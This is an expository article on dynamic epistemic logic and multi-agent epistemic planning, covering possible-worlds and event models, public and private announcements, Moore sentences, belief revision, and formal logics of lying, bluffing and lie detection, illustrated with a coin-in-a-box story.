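# How agents change what other agents believe: sensing, announcing, distracting, and the line between informing and deceiving

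## Beliefs about beliefs, and the actions that change them

An epistemic action is one meant to change what some agent believes or notices. An agent is anything that can hold beliefs and act on them, whether a person, a robot or a program. Examples of epistemic actions include looking into a box, telling a colleague the time, and chatting to a guard so that he misses what goes on behind him. The term covers both honest and deceptive actions. Logicians and AI researchers use small formal models of such actions to work out what each agent believes after somebody has acted, including what each believes about the others' beliefs.

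*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, by Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, opens with a story about three agents, A, B and C, in a room with a box containing a coin. None of them knows whether the coin lies heads or tails. The box has a lock, and only A has the key. An agent can find out how the coin lies by peeking, but only once the box is open. Anyone looking at the box while another agent peeks will conclude that the other now knows how the coin lies, but will learn nothing about the coin. An agent can distract another, who then stops looking at the box, or signal to another, who then starts looking. An agent can also call out how the coin lies to everyone listening. All three agents know these rules and know that the others know them.

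A wants to learn which side of the coin faces up, and she wants B to know that she has learned it and C to notice nothing. The first goal is about the coin, while the other two are about what other agents believe about A. She can achieve all three with four actions in the right order. To work this out, she has to keep track of the box, who is looking at it, and what each onlooker will conclude from her behaviour.

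Baral and colleagues sort the actions in the story into four groups:

- actions that change the world, such as opening the box;
- actions that change what an agent knows, such as peeking;
- actions that work on the beliefs of others, such as peeking while others look on;
- actions that change who will notice later actions, such as distracting or signalling.

Older work on planning has no counterpart to the last two groups because it was written for a single agent, who would have no use for steering anyone else's beliefs or attention. The groups overlap. A's peek belongs to one group if she is alone with the box and to two if B is watching, although she does the same thing in both cases.

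The paper's formal language divides actions more coarsely, into world-altering actions, sensing actions (by which an agent finds out whether something is true) and announcements. It classes distracting C as world-altering because it treats whether C is looking at the box as a fact about the room, like whether the box is open.

This work combines two lines of research. Its models of belief come from dynamic epistemic logic, which began with Jan Plaza's logic of public announcements in 1989 and took its most influential form in the 1998 work of Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki. Its notation for actions comes from the action languages that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz developed in AI in the early 1990s. These languages are used to describe, in near-English, what an action requires and what it causes.

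### Possible worlds

This example uses only the coin, without the lock and key. The coin lies heads, but nobody in the room knows this. A possible-worlds model of the situation, also called a Kripke model after the logician Saul Kripke, is a graph with two points, or worlds. The coin lies heads in one world, which is marked as the real one, and tails in the other. Arrows labeled with agents' names connect the worlds. An arrow for A from world w to world v means that, if w were the real world, A would consider v possible. Here each of the three agents has an arrow from each world to the other and from each world to itself, because in both worlds none of them knows how the coin lies.

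Belief is then a matter of following arrows. Write Bel(i, φ) for "agent i believes that φ", where φ is any statement. (The papers write a bold B with the agent as a subscript.) The definition is:

- Bel(i, φ) is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that i's arrows from w reach.

From the heads world, A's arrows lead to both worlds. The coin lies heads in one and tails in the other, so A believes neither that it lies heads nor that it lies tails.

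The statement φ may itself be about belief, so the model can represent second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about another agent's beliefs. For example, B believes that A does not believe "heads", because B's arrows from the real world reach both worlds, and at each of them A has an arrow to the tails world. Third-order and higher beliefs work in the same way, and the graph stays the same size. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, say that planning researchers put all agents' beliefs into one such model for efficiency, because a program can then predict a sequence of actions by updating only that model, action by action.

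Arrows that start from unreal worlds help represent what one agent believes about another's beliefs. Burigana and Fabiano (2026) give an example in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, the official guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 International Planning Competition. Four blocks stand in three columns, and three agents watch through cameras. The agent with the overhead camera sees only the top block of each column, so for this agent the fourth block may be under any of the three. The agent with the camera on the left also sees down the left column, where the fourth block is. This agent has no doubts, so its only arrow from the real world leads back to the real world. The graph also needs arrows for the left-hand agent between the two unreal worlds, where the fourth block is in the middle or right column. The overhead agent cannot exclude those worlds, and in them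 the left-hand agent would see only one block in the left column and be unsure which of the other two columns held the fourth. Without those arrows, the model would misrepresent what the overhead agent thinks about the left-hand agent.

Possible-worlds models idealise how agents reason. If an agent believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ, the definition of belief guarantees that it also believes ψ. Such an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person does.

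### Common knowledge

The rules of the coin story are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Write E(φ) for "everyone in the group believes φ". Common knowledge of φ is then the endless conjunction

- C(φ) = E(φ) and E(E(φ)) and E(E(E(φ))) and so on.

φ is common knowledge at w when φ is true at every world that can be reached from w by a chain of one or more arrows belonging to members of the group. Burigana and Fabiano state this as a definition, and it means nobody has to check infinitely many conditions. In the two-world picture of the coin, such chains reach both worlds, and in neither does anyone have a belief about how the coin lies. So it is common knowledge that nobody knows this.

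The philosopher David Lewis used a traffic example to explain why no finite number of levels of knowing what others know is enough. Even if every driver knows that people drive on the right, a driver who thinks the oncoming driver may not know it has reason to worry. Even if everyone also knows that everyone knows, a driver may suspect that the oncoming driver thinks he doesn't know, and will swerve for that reason. The same argument applies at every further level.

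The papers define common knowledge slightly differently. Baral and colleagues start the conjunction one step earlier, with φ itself, so only true statements can be common knowledge. Under Burigana and Fabiano's definition, a group can have a common belief that is false, so they speak of common knowledge or common belief, depending on whether the arrows are read as knowledge or belief.

### Why belief and not knowledge

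An agent can know something only if it is true. In the graph, this means that every world must have an arrow to itself for every agent, so that no agent rules out the world they are actually in. The two-world graph of the coin meets this requirement, but many situations of interest do not.

Suppose that A has found out that the coin lies heads, while C still believes that nobody knows. (We ignore B here.) The two old worlds cannot represent this, so we add a third, in which the coin also lies heads, and make it the real one. A's only arrow from there is a loop, so A correctly believes that the coin lies heads. C's arrows from there lead to the two old worlds, in which A does not know how the coin lies, so C wrongly believes that A does not know. The new world differs from the old heads world only in its arrows, that is, in what the agents believe.

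If the operator stood for knowledge, C would have to "know" something false. Baral and colleagues make this point about their own story, so they model belief, read as "to the best of my information". Logicians usually require that agents do not contradict themselves, which means that in the graph every world has at least one outgoing arrow for each agent. They also require that agents are right about their own minds: agents believe that they believe what they believe, and are aware of what they have no belief about. Belief differs from knowledge only in that it need not be true. An agent has a false belief about the coin when all its arrows from the real world lead to worlds where the coin lies the other way.

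### Who notices what

In the last example from the coin story, C is wrong because it did not look. Baral and colleagues distinguish three kinds of observer. A full observer sees an action and its result. A partial observer sees the action but not the result. An oblivious agent does not notice the action, so its beliefs stay the same.

An agent's grade depends on the action and the moment. If B is looking at the box when A opens it, B is a full observer, because anyone who sees a box being opened sees that it is open. If B is looking when A peeks, B is only a partial observer, because B sees that A has learned something but not what it is. The paper allows only full observers and oblivious agents for world-altering actions, but allows all three grades for sensing actions and announcements. The modeler writes the conditions as rules, for example, that B is aware of A's peek if B is looking,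 and a program applies them to the current state to determine each agent's grade.

The scheme makes the strong assumption that everyone who notices the action, fully or partially, also knows which grade everyone else has. In the story, this means that when A thinks C is not looking, C is not looking. But an agent who wants to keep something from C could be wrong about that, and later work tries to allow for such mistakes. Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues, in *A New Semantics for Action Language mA∗* (mA∗ is the language of Baral and colleagues), write that a main criticism of the original is that it cannot handle wrong beliefs about who can observe what, and they propose a new semantics to fix this. Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues (2024), in *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability*, set the grades separately in each possible world, so C can be watching in the real world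 and looking away in every world that A considers possible.

### Event models and the product update

We still need a rule that turns the model before an action into the model after it. In ordinary planning, an action consists of a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and an effect. This is not enough when agents disagree about what has just happened. Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) describes how a set of possible events with arrows can represent doubt about what took place, in the same way that a set of possible worlds with arrows represents doubt about how things are.

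Such a graph is an event model. Each event e has a precondition pre(e), which may itself be about beliefs, and postconditions that determine which facts hold afterwards. An arrow for agent i from event e to event f means that if e happened, i considers it possible that f happened. The event that actually happened is marked. If no event in the model changes any fact, the action is purely epistemic.

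Three patterns of arrows represent the three grades of observer. Baral and colleagues model an action that settles a yes-or-no question in front of some of the agents with three events: the answer is yes, the answer is no, and nothing happened. The "yes" event can occur only where the true answer is yes, the "no" event only where it is no, and the "nothing" event anywhere.

| Grade | Arrows from "yes" | Arrows from "no" | Arrows from "nothing" |
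|---|---|---|---|
| Full observer | to "yes" | to "no" | to "nothing" |
| Partial observer | to "yes" and "no" | to "yes" and "no" | to "nothing" |
| Oblivious agent | to "nothing" | to "nothing" | to "nothing" |

The product update combines the old model with the event model. In words: a new world is an old world paired with an event whose precondition holds there, and an agent links two pairs only if it links both the worlds and the events. In the notation of Burigana and Fabiano, slightly simplified, with R for the arrows between worlds and Q for the arrows between events:

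- New worlds: W′ = {(w, e) : pre(e) is true at w}.
- New arrows: (w, e) R′ᵢ (v, f) exactly when w Rᵢ v and e Qᵢ f.
- New facts: p is true at (w, e) exactly when the postcondition of e for p is true at w.
- The new real world is the old real world paired with the event that really took place.

Under the rule for arrows, an agent considers the pair (v, f) possible only if it already considered v possible and what it noticed is consistent with f. An agent can therefore watch everything closely and still be unsure afterwards because of earlier doubts. It can also start with no doubts or errors and end up wrong because it was mistaken about what happened.

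The "nothing" event has no precondition and changes no fact, so every old world survives when paired with it, and these pairs form an intact copy of the old model. An oblivious agent's arrows lead from the real world into that copy, so its beliefs of every order stay the same. This is how the product update produces the kind of picture drawn above for C, with two worlds that agree about the coin but differ in what A knows. Updates can also make the model larger. Two worlds and three events give up to six pairs, and the next action multiplies that number again.

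Event models are tedious to write by hand, and Baral and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that a single action can require many of them. If A announces that the coin lies heads, the event model depends on who is listening. There is one for B and C both attentive, another for B alone, and so on, and the number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Baral and colleagues' language has a single entry for the announcement and derives the event model from the current state. Burigana and Fabiano achieve much the same result by drawing the event model's arrows for types of observer and letting the state determine each agent's type.

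A harder problem arises when an agent meets evidence against something it is sure of. The product update can only keep or drop possibilities the agent already had, so it cannot bring back one the agent has ruled out. If C is certain that the coin lies tails and then fully observes an event that can happen only if it lies heads, C has no arrows left and, by the definition of belief, believes every statement, including contradictions. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015) set such cases aside in the first version of *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*. The 2019 version adds a repair for full observers who are wrong about the fact in question, which replaces their arrows from the real world with a single loop before the update. Thielscher and Son (2026), who propose their own revision rules, write that there is still no established theory of how to update a possible-worlds model when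 a belief turns out to be false.

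## Sensing and truthful announcements: who learns what

The product update gives sensible results as long as nobody is wrong about the coin. A's peek is the simplest case. Suppose only A and B are in the room. The box is open and the coin lies heads up, but neither knows which side is up. A peeks while B watches.

The event model is the one given above for settling a yes-or-no question, with the events "A sees heads", "A sees tails" and "nothing happens". A is a full observer and B a partial one. In the language of Baral and colleagues, both "sees" events also require that A can peek, meaning that the box is open and she is looking at it.

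Of the six pairs of old worlds and events, two are impossible, because A cannot see heads when the coin lies tails, or tails when it lies heads. Four worlds remain:

- (heads, sees heads), which is the real world;
- (tails, sees tails);
- (heads, nothing);
- (tails, nothing).

A and B both noticed the peek, so no arrow leads from the real world to the "nothing" worlds, and we can ignore them. A's only arrow from the real world is a loop. B's arrows lead to the real world and to (tails, sees tails), because B was unsure about the coin before and saw nothing that would settle the matter. The beliefs can now be read off:

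- Bel(A, heads) is true.
- Bel(B, heads) and Bel(B, tails) are both false.
- Bel(B, Bel(A, heads) or Bel(A, tails)) is true, because A believes "heads" in one of the worlds that B considers possible and "tails" in the other.

B believes that either A believes "heads" or A believes "tails", but has no belief about which.

### Sensing openly or secretly

A's peek changed B's beliefs even though A told B nothing. Before the peek, B believed that A did not know how the coin lay, and now B believes that she does. If B had been unsure whether the box was open, the peek would also have shown B that it was, because worlds with a closed box do not meet the precondition for either "sees" event.

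Suppose A peeks at the coin while B watches and C looks away. C still believes that nobody knows how the coin lies. *Multi-Agent Action Modeling through Action Sequences and Perspective Fluents* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2014) compares this case with a peek that neither B nor C notices. A learns the same thing about the coin in both cases. But when B watches, A and B have common knowledge that A knows how the coin lies and B does not. When nobody watches, B and C both falsely believe that A does not know.

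An agent may therefore have a reason to sense openly if it wants others to know that it is informed, or secretly if it does not. In another example from Baral and colleagues, A reads a file on C's computer to find out whether somebody plans to attack her organisation tomorrow. If C saw her reading it, C would learn nothing about the attack but would realise that she now knew the date.

An onlooker may also be unsure whether any sensing took place. In an example from *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Anne has a letter that would tell her whether a statement p is true. She leaves it unopened, but for all Bob can tell, she may have read it and learned whether p is true. Bob used to know that Anne did not know this. Now he thinks she might, although she has learned nothing. Bob fits none of the three grades of observer, since a partial observer is sure that the sensing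 took place and an oblivious agent is sure that it did not.

### Public, semi-private and private announcements

An announcement has the same three-event structure as a sensing action, but the announcer chooses the event. The coin determines whether A sees heads or tails when she peeks, whereas A herself chooses to announce that the coin lies heads. In the early languages, she can announce only true statements.

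Suppose that A has found out that the coin lies heads and tells B. What the third agent, C, ends up believing depends on how much C notices:

| Announcement | What B believes afterwards | What C believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public: C hears it too | The coin lies heads, and C believes so too | The coin lies heads, and B believes so too |
| Semi-private: C sees A telling B but cannot hear | The coin lies heads, and C does not know this | B now knows how the coin lies |
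| Private: C notices nothing | The coin lies heads, and C does not know this | The same as before, including that B does not know |

A public announcement needs only one event, which deletes every world in which the statement is false. Listeners can also learn about the speaker. In the coin story, an agent can call out "tails" only if it believes the coin lies tails, so anyone who hears the call learns what the caller believes.

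Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, describe a semi-private case. Anne and Bob do not know whether their company's board has passed a policy. Carl, who has come from the meeting, tells Bob. Anne sees them talking but is too far away to hear. Afterwards Bob knows whether the policy passed, Anne does not, and Anne knows that Bob knows. The resulting graph is the same as the one for A's peek, with Bob in place of A and Anne in place of B. Anne and Bob end up with the same beliefs about the policy as if Bob had read the minutes in front of her.

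They then change the example so that Carl speaks aloud to both, but in French, which Bob understands and Anne does not. The same event model seems to apply, because Bob can tell the two possible messages apart and Anne cannot. But after the update, Anne knows that Bob understood and Bob knows that Anne did not, although the story gives no reason to think either knows which languages the other speaks. This happens because the agents all know, in effect, the arrows of the event model. To represent Anne's doubt, the modeler has to add worlds in which Bob speaks no French, and a third event in which Carl speaks and Bob fails to understand. If Anne does speak French, the modeler also has to split that third event into two, one for each message. Nalls and Bjorndahl avoid these repairs by letting what an agent can tell apart vary from world to world, so that others can be unsure about it. Buckingham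 and colleagues later did something similar for the grades of observer.

An announcement can be private even if C is within earshot and watching. In one example from Baral and colleagues, A and B have agreed that A will raise her hand if the coin lies heads. C doesn't know about this agreement, so C counts as oblivious even if C sees A raise her hand.

### Telling everyone together

Public and private announcements can give everyone the same belief about the coin and still have different results. Suppose that A knows the coin lies heads, B and C don't know how it lies, and all three are aware of this. If A tells B and C together, the update deletes the tails world. Each agent's only arrow in the remaining world leads back to that world, so it is common belief that the coin lies heads.

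Now suppose A tells B in private and then tells C in private. B and C both believe "heads", as before. But C did not notice A talking to B, so C still believes that B does not know. For the same reason, B believes that C does not know. The model now has five worlds: the real one, one that represents what B believes, one that represents what C believes, and the two old ones, where B and C are still ignorant.

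A could go back to B and add that C knows too. This would correct B's belief about C, but C would still be wrong about B. If A then went to C, B would not know about that conversation. After every private message, the agent who did not receive it has outdated beliefs about the other, so B and C never reach common belief, however many messages A sends. Common belief matters when they have to coordinate, as Lewis's drivers do.

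### Statements that become false when someone announces them

It is raining, and B, who is indoors, does not know it. A truthfully tells B, "It is raining and you do not know it." The announcement deletes every world in which this statement is false, including every world in which it is not raining. B now has arrows only to worlds where it is raining, so B believes that it is raining, and the second half of A's statement has become false.

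Logicians call "p and you do not know that p" a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) describes it as the most typical self-refuting statement, one that becomes false when announced if it was true before. A statement is successful if it stays true when announced whenever it was true before. "The coin lies heads" is successful because announcing it does not move the coin. *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) proves that the negation of a Moore sentence is always successful. In the rain example, the negation is "either it is not raining, or you know that it is."

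Moore's own puzzle was about a speaker who says, "It is raining but I do not believe it." This could be true, but the speaker cannot consistently believe it. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) connects the two puzzles because the sentences differ only in whether they are about "I" or "you", and a listener who accepted A's sentence as it stands would be in the same position as Moore's speaker. It also shows that combining two Moore sentences can remove the problem. Suppose A says, "Either it is raining and you do not know it, or it is windy and you do not know it." If B had no idea about either, B can now rule out only the case in which it is neither raining nor windy. B still does not know whether it is raining or whether it is windy, so A's statement remains true, and B can believe it.

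An agent therefore cannot always make another agent believe a statement by announcing it. This problem does not arise in the first version of Baral and colleagues' language, because its agents can announce only facts about the world, not about beliefs.

### When an observation contradicts a belief

That version also limits sensing to removing doubt, because the product update cannot bring back a possibility that an agent has ruled out. Baral and colleagues' proof that sensing has the intended results covers only cases in which no full or partial observer already has a belief about the fact. Their result for announcements excludes observers who believe the opposite of what the speaker announces. The planner in *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) doesn't let any agent start with a false belief unless the user specifies the starting model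 directly. An agent can still acquire false beliefs by failing to notice things, but looking again will not correct them.

One remedy in the logical literature is to rank the possible worlds by plausibility, so that an agent whose favoured worlds turn out to be wrong can fall back on others. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, have a simpler one. They do without the graph and store two yes-or-no entries for each agent and fact. The first records whether the agent has a true belief about the fact. The second records whether the agent has a "mere belief", which is a belief about something it is not observing. There are four combinations:

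| True belief | Mere belief | The agent's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Observes the fact, and so knows it |
| Yes | Yes | Has a belief that happens to be right ("lucky belief") |
| No | Yes | Has a false belief |
| No | No | Has no belief either way |

Their main example is the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to test whether children can reason about other people's beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Children under four tend to get this wrong, as do many older children with autism.

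At the start, the marble is in the basket and both girls observe it. When Sally leaves, her mere-belief entry changes to "yes", and her belief about the marble becomes merely lucky. Whenever a fact changes, the true-belief entry flips for every agent with a mere belief about it. So when Anne moves the marble, Sally's lucky belief becomes false, although nothing has happened to Sally. It would become lucky again if Anne put the marble back. Sally returns still believing that the marble is in the basket.

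If Sally then looks and sees the marble in the box, she performs an action called "starting to observe". This sets her true-belief entry to "yes" and her mere-belief entry to "no", whatever they were before, and so corrects her error. The model avoids the difficulty of bringing back a world that Sally had ruled out, which arises with possible-worlds models, because it records only whether her belief is right.

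The method also handles beliefs about beliefs. In one variant, Sally leaves the room but peeks through a window, without Anne noticing, and sees the marble being moved. Sally then knows where it is, but Anne falsely believes that Sally still expects to find it in the basket. In another variant, Sally reaches the window only after the move, so she has to give up a false belief about the marble, but the final state is the same. If Anne then notices her at the window, Anne also corrects her belief about what Sally believes.

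This simplicity limits what the formalism can represent. Agents never forget what they last saw or grow less sure of it. They can acquire beliefs only by observing, not through announcements, so nobody can tell Sally where the marble is. Engesser and colleagues point out that if one agent can see that another is not observing a fact, the first agent must know whether the other has a lucky belief, a false belief or none. The formalism therefore cannot represent someone who sees that Sally is out of the room but does not know what she believes about the marble.

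Other researchers have kept the possible-worlds model and changed how it updates. Thielscher and Son take the rules that logicians use to judge how a single agent should revise its beliefs and adapt them to several agents. For example, an agent should end up with the new belief and without contradictions. They describe a simplest method that satisfies their rules for a single revision. If A learns something that contradicts what she believed, every agent loses all its beliefs about the world, even an agent B who noticed nothing, and only A gets the new belief.

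Their more refined method uses an event model that can alter the facts in the worlds an agent considers possible. If A was certain of "tails" and learns "heads", the update turns the coin over in each world she considered possible, changing as little else as it can. The other agents' beliefs about the world stay the same. The method satisfies the rules for a single revision but not all of those for a series of revisions. Oddly, A's own arrows lead from her revised worlds back to the old ones, so she believes "heads" while believing that she believes "tails". The rules allow this because they cover only beliefs about the world. Thielscher and Son leave rules for higher-order beliefs and a general treatment of announcements to later work.

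An agent sometimes needs to become less certain without adopting the opposite belief. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) extends event models with a second set of arrows for this purpose. In one example, Bob tells Alice that something she had ruled out might be true.

### What the models assume about speakers and listeners

In the early languages, speakers can announce only what is true, which rules out both lies and honest mistakes, such as A reporting "heads" because she misread the coin. Observation is equally reliable, so no agent can mislead others by staging a scene.

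Attentive listeners are assumed to believe whatever they hear. They do not consider whether the speaker is competent or has a motive to deceive, so the speaker's record makes no difference. They also do not ask why the speaker mentioned this fact and not another, which matters when speakers choose which truths to tell. The assumption is harmless if every statement is true, but it leaves listeners with no protection once speakers can lie.

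The models also assume that everyone reasons perfectly, so a plan can rely on B drawing a particular conclusion from A's peek, even one about what A thinks B has concluded. With a real agent, such a plan can fail even if B sees everything it was supposed to see. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses this idealised reasoning as a standard for language models. It applies the product update action by action to work out who believes what, and trains a second model to score each step of a language model's reasoning about beliefs.

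An agent can also fail to believe what it has just observed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies AI agents that sometimes act as if they had not seen something in front of them. When the researchers corrected the agents' beliefs by hand to match the true state of the environment, success rates rose markedly, both for agents trained on examples and for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents could work out what to do once they had the right belief, but had failed to form it from what they saw.

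## Lies and bluffs, and whether the listener believes them

Suppose A peeks into the box, sees heads, and tells B "tails". The early languages cannot represent this lie, because their announcements must be true. A model that allows lies has to distinguish them from other announcements and needs a rule for what B believes after hearing "tails".

### Sorting announcements by what the speaker believes

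Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, an earlier version of his *Dynamics of lying*, sorts announcements by the speaker's own belief. When A announces φ, her announcement is:

- truthful if Bel(A, φ);
- a lie if Bel(A, not φ);
- a bluff if neither Bel(A, φ) nor Bel(A, not φ).

As long as A does not contradict herself, exactly one of these conditions holds. None of them depends on whether φ is true. If the coin shows heads but A misread it as tails, she is truthful if she reports tails and lying if she reports heads.

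Van Ditmarsch considers a wider definition of bluffing, under which A bluffs whenever she lacks the belief she expresses. He rejects it because it would make every lie a bluff, and people usually think it worse to say what you believe to be false than to say what you have no belief about. Even with the narrower definition, the line between lying and bluffing is not quite sharp. If A says "tails" without having looked, she is bluffing, but if she says "I believe it's tails", she is lying, because she knows she has no such belief. Van Ditmarsch would rather count both as bluffs, and he shows how to rewrite any statement in a standard form that settles such cases.

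These conditions leave out intention and morality. In van Ditmarsch's informal definition, a liar also wants the listener to believe the lie, but his logic cannot express this. Philosophers disagree about whether a lie must aim to deceive. The formula also counts as lies some remarks that most people would call tactful. In one of his examples, two people in a department both know that a colleague is getting divorced, and each knows that the other knows, but they have never discussed it. One of them raises the subject by saying, "You may not know that she is getting divorced."

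### How a lie changes the model

The event model for an announcement by A has three events: she is truthful, she lies, or she bluffs. The preconditions are the ones listed above. A knows which event is taking place, so each event has an arrow for A only to itself. All of B's arrows lead to the truthful event, because B takes A at her word. Each world meets exactly one of the preconditions, so the product update adds no worlds. It only removes some of B's arrows:

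- B keeps an arrow from w to v exactly when Bel(A, φ) is true at v.
- A keeps all her arrows.

In the coin example there are two worlds, heads (the real one) and tails. A knows how the coin lies, so her arrows are loops. B has arrows from each world to both. When A says "tails", B loses every arrow to the heads world, because A believes "heads" there. His remaining arrows lead to the tails world, and the result is:

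- Bel(A, heads) is true, so A does not fall for her own lie.
- Bel(B, tails) is true, so B has a false belief.
- Bel(B, Bel(A, tails)) is true, so B is also wrong about A.
- Bel(A, Bel(B, tails)) is true, so A is aware that the lie has worked.

The heads world is the real one, so it has to stay in the model. The update therefore cannot simply delete the worlds where the statement is false, as it does for a truthful public announcement. Treating the lie as a false public announcement that A believes "tails" would not help either, because A would be among the listeners and would lose her only arrow from the real world.

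A bluff removes the same arrows, so B's reaction depends on what he thinks A could have found out. If B is sure that A has not peeked, he considers no world possible in which she believes "tails", so he is left with no arrows. A can bluff successfully only if B thinks she may have peeked. Van Ditmarsch proposes a similar but stronger condition for a successful lie: A believes φ is false, B thinks φ may be true, and they have common knowledge that A has a belief about φ and B has none.

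### When the listener already has a view

B believed A's lie about the coin because he had no view of his own and no reason to doubt her. *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023), which describes a planner that can include lies in its plans, makes this a general rule. A listener believes a lie or a bluff only if he is unsure about the statement and cannot work out that the speaker is being untruthful. If he is already certain of the answer, rightly or wrongly, or realises that the speaker is lying, his view does not change. For example, if B is sure that A believes "heads" but not that she is right, he will recognise "tails" as a lie and remain unsure about the coin.

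To get these results, Pham and colleagues attach conditions to the arrows of the event model. One event can occur only where the statement is true, and another only where it is false. If B is unsure whether the statement is true and does not suspect A of lying, he has an arrow only to the "true" event, so he believes A. If he is certain that the statement is false, he has no arrow to the "true" event, so he stays certain. If he is unsure but knows that A is lying, he has arrows to both events and remains unsure.

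Van Ditmarsch's simplest logic has no such conditions. Suppose B has also seen that the coin lies heads when A tells him "tails". B's only arrow leads to the heads world, where A does not believe "tails". The update removes that arrow, so B ends up believing everything, including contradictions. Van Ditmarsch calls a listener credulous if he accepts everything he is told, even when it makes his beliefs inconsistent, and offers two alternatives.

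A sceptical listener ignores whatever contradicts his beliefs. To model this, van Ditmarsch adds events for the case in which B already believes the opposite of what A says. B keeps his beliefs about the coin and leaves open whether A is mistaken, bluffing or lying. A cannot tell from the announcement alone whether B has accepted it. Someone who rejects an announcement may still change his beliefs about what others believe. If C is sure that the coin is heads up but thinks B may be unsure, then after hearing A say "tails", C has to allow that B may now believe it.

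This kind of scepticism prevents others from talking B out of his false beliefs as well as his true ones. If he is wrongly certain of "tails", nothing anyone says will change his mind.

A belief-revising listener gives up the old belief and accepts the new statement. This requires a ranking of the worlds that he cannot rule out, from most to least plausible. He believes what is true in the most plausible worlds, and he knows only what is true in all of them. The events have a ranking too. B considers it most plausible that A is truthful, less plausible that she is bluffing, and least plausible that she is lying. After the update, the ranking of events takes priority:

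- (w, e) is more plausible than (v, f) exactly when e is more plausible than f, or when e and f are equally plausible and w is more plausible than v.

Suppose B believes the coin lies heads but has not looked, and he assumes that A has. A, who saw heads, says "tails". B now considers two worlds possible, (heads, A lies) and (tails, A is truthful). He finds honesty more plausible than lying, so he ranks the tails world higher and stops believing "heads", but the heads world stays in the model at a lower rank. If B then looks into the box and sees heads, he rules out the tails world and concludes that A lied. If he had also allowed for the possibility that A misread the coin, he would prefer that explanation, since an honest mistake counts as truthful.

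This listener can recover from a lie, but he is also easy to deceive. Because the ranking of events comes first, B believes whatever A said last, however confident he was before. If she now says "heads", he switches back. Van Ditmarsch describes similar behaviour in the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever lied. The hero asserts something, denies it, then asserts it again, and his friends believe him every time. Van Ditmarsch lists the lack of degrees of confidence as a limit of his approach. Repeated evidence does not make a belief stronger, and an agent believes a lie either completely or not at all.

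### Inconsistent beliefs as a sign that someone has lied

Schwarzentruber (2017), in *Intelligent artificial agents that detect and produce lies*, detects lies by checking whether a listener has run out of arrows, which means that the listener's beliefs are inconsistent. He assumes that agents consider the real world possible unless someone has lied to them. A true announcement never removes an arrow to the real world, so an agent whose beliefs become inconsistent has detected a lie. A program can check for this by computing the model after each announcement. To escape detection, a liar must therefore keep the listener's beliefs consistent.

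Van Ditmarsch illustrates such detection with an old riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered natural number, which may be 0, and both know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, so Anne thinks Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks Anne has 2 or 4.

Anne begins by saying, "I know your number." This is a lie, because she could know his number only if she had 0, which would mean that Bill had 1. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, and she couldn't know his number with either. He loses all his arrows and can reply, "That's a lie." Anne could not be sure that he would catch her, because for all she knew, he had 1. In that case he would have thought that she might have 0, and he would have believed her. His beliefs would then be consistent but false, and the test would miss the lie because it detects only lies that conflict with what the listener already believes.

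If Bill is sceptical, he keeps his old beliefs and is still unsure whether Anne has 2 or 4. But as van Ditmarsch points out, the failed lie gives him a reason to favour 2. If Anne had 4, she would think Bill had 3 or 5 and know that he could not believe her in either case, so the lie was worth trying only if she had 2. This conclusion cannot be derived in the logic, because the logic does not represent Anne's reasons for speaking.

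The test also depends on Schwarzentruber's assumption. Outside a riddle, people have false beliefs for many reasons, and an honest mistake can contradict what a listener believes, as a lie can. Bill can be sure that Anne is lying because the rules of the game are common knowledge, so he knows what she could have known. Van Ditmarsch notes that a listener who has only beliefs, which may be wrong, cannot reliably tell a liar from someone who is mistaken. If the contradiction appears only after several announcements, the listener also cannot tell from the empty set of arrows which announcement was false.

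### Trusting, mistrusting and ignoring the speaker

Whether people believe an announcement also depends on the setting. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck, Sietsma and colleagues) treats lies in public discourse as always believed and lies in Liar's Dice, a game in which players expect them, as never believed. *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* (Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues, 2021) lets the response vary by listener. For each pair of agents, the modeler specifies one agent's attitude towards the other and the condition under which it holds.

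Full observers can be trustful, mistrustful or stubborn. Partial observers, who do not hear which side of the coin A names, can be impassive or doubtful. Suppose the coin lies heads, A knows this, and everyone is aware that she knows how it lies. Nobody else has a view. A calls out "tails". The rules give these results:

| Attitude | Rule | Belief about the coin after the lie | Belief about A |
|---|---|---|---|
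| Trustful | Believes what A says | Tails | A believes "tails" |
| Mistrustful | Believes the opposite | Heads | A believes "heads" |
| Stubborn | Hears A but keeps own view | Still none | A believes "tails" |
| Impassive | Does not hear the content and keeps own view | Still none | A knows how the coin lies |
| Doubtful | Does not hear the content and drops any view | Still none | A knows how the coin lies |

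The impassive and doubtful listeners end up alike here only because neither had a view beforehand. If both had believed "heads" at first, the impassive one would still believe it, but the doubtful one would not.

The stubborn listener avoids a false belief about the coin but forms a false one about A, because the rules make stubborn agents assume the speaker is honest. Fabiano says in his doctoral thesis, *Planning while Believing to Know*, that a modeler can easily change this assumption.

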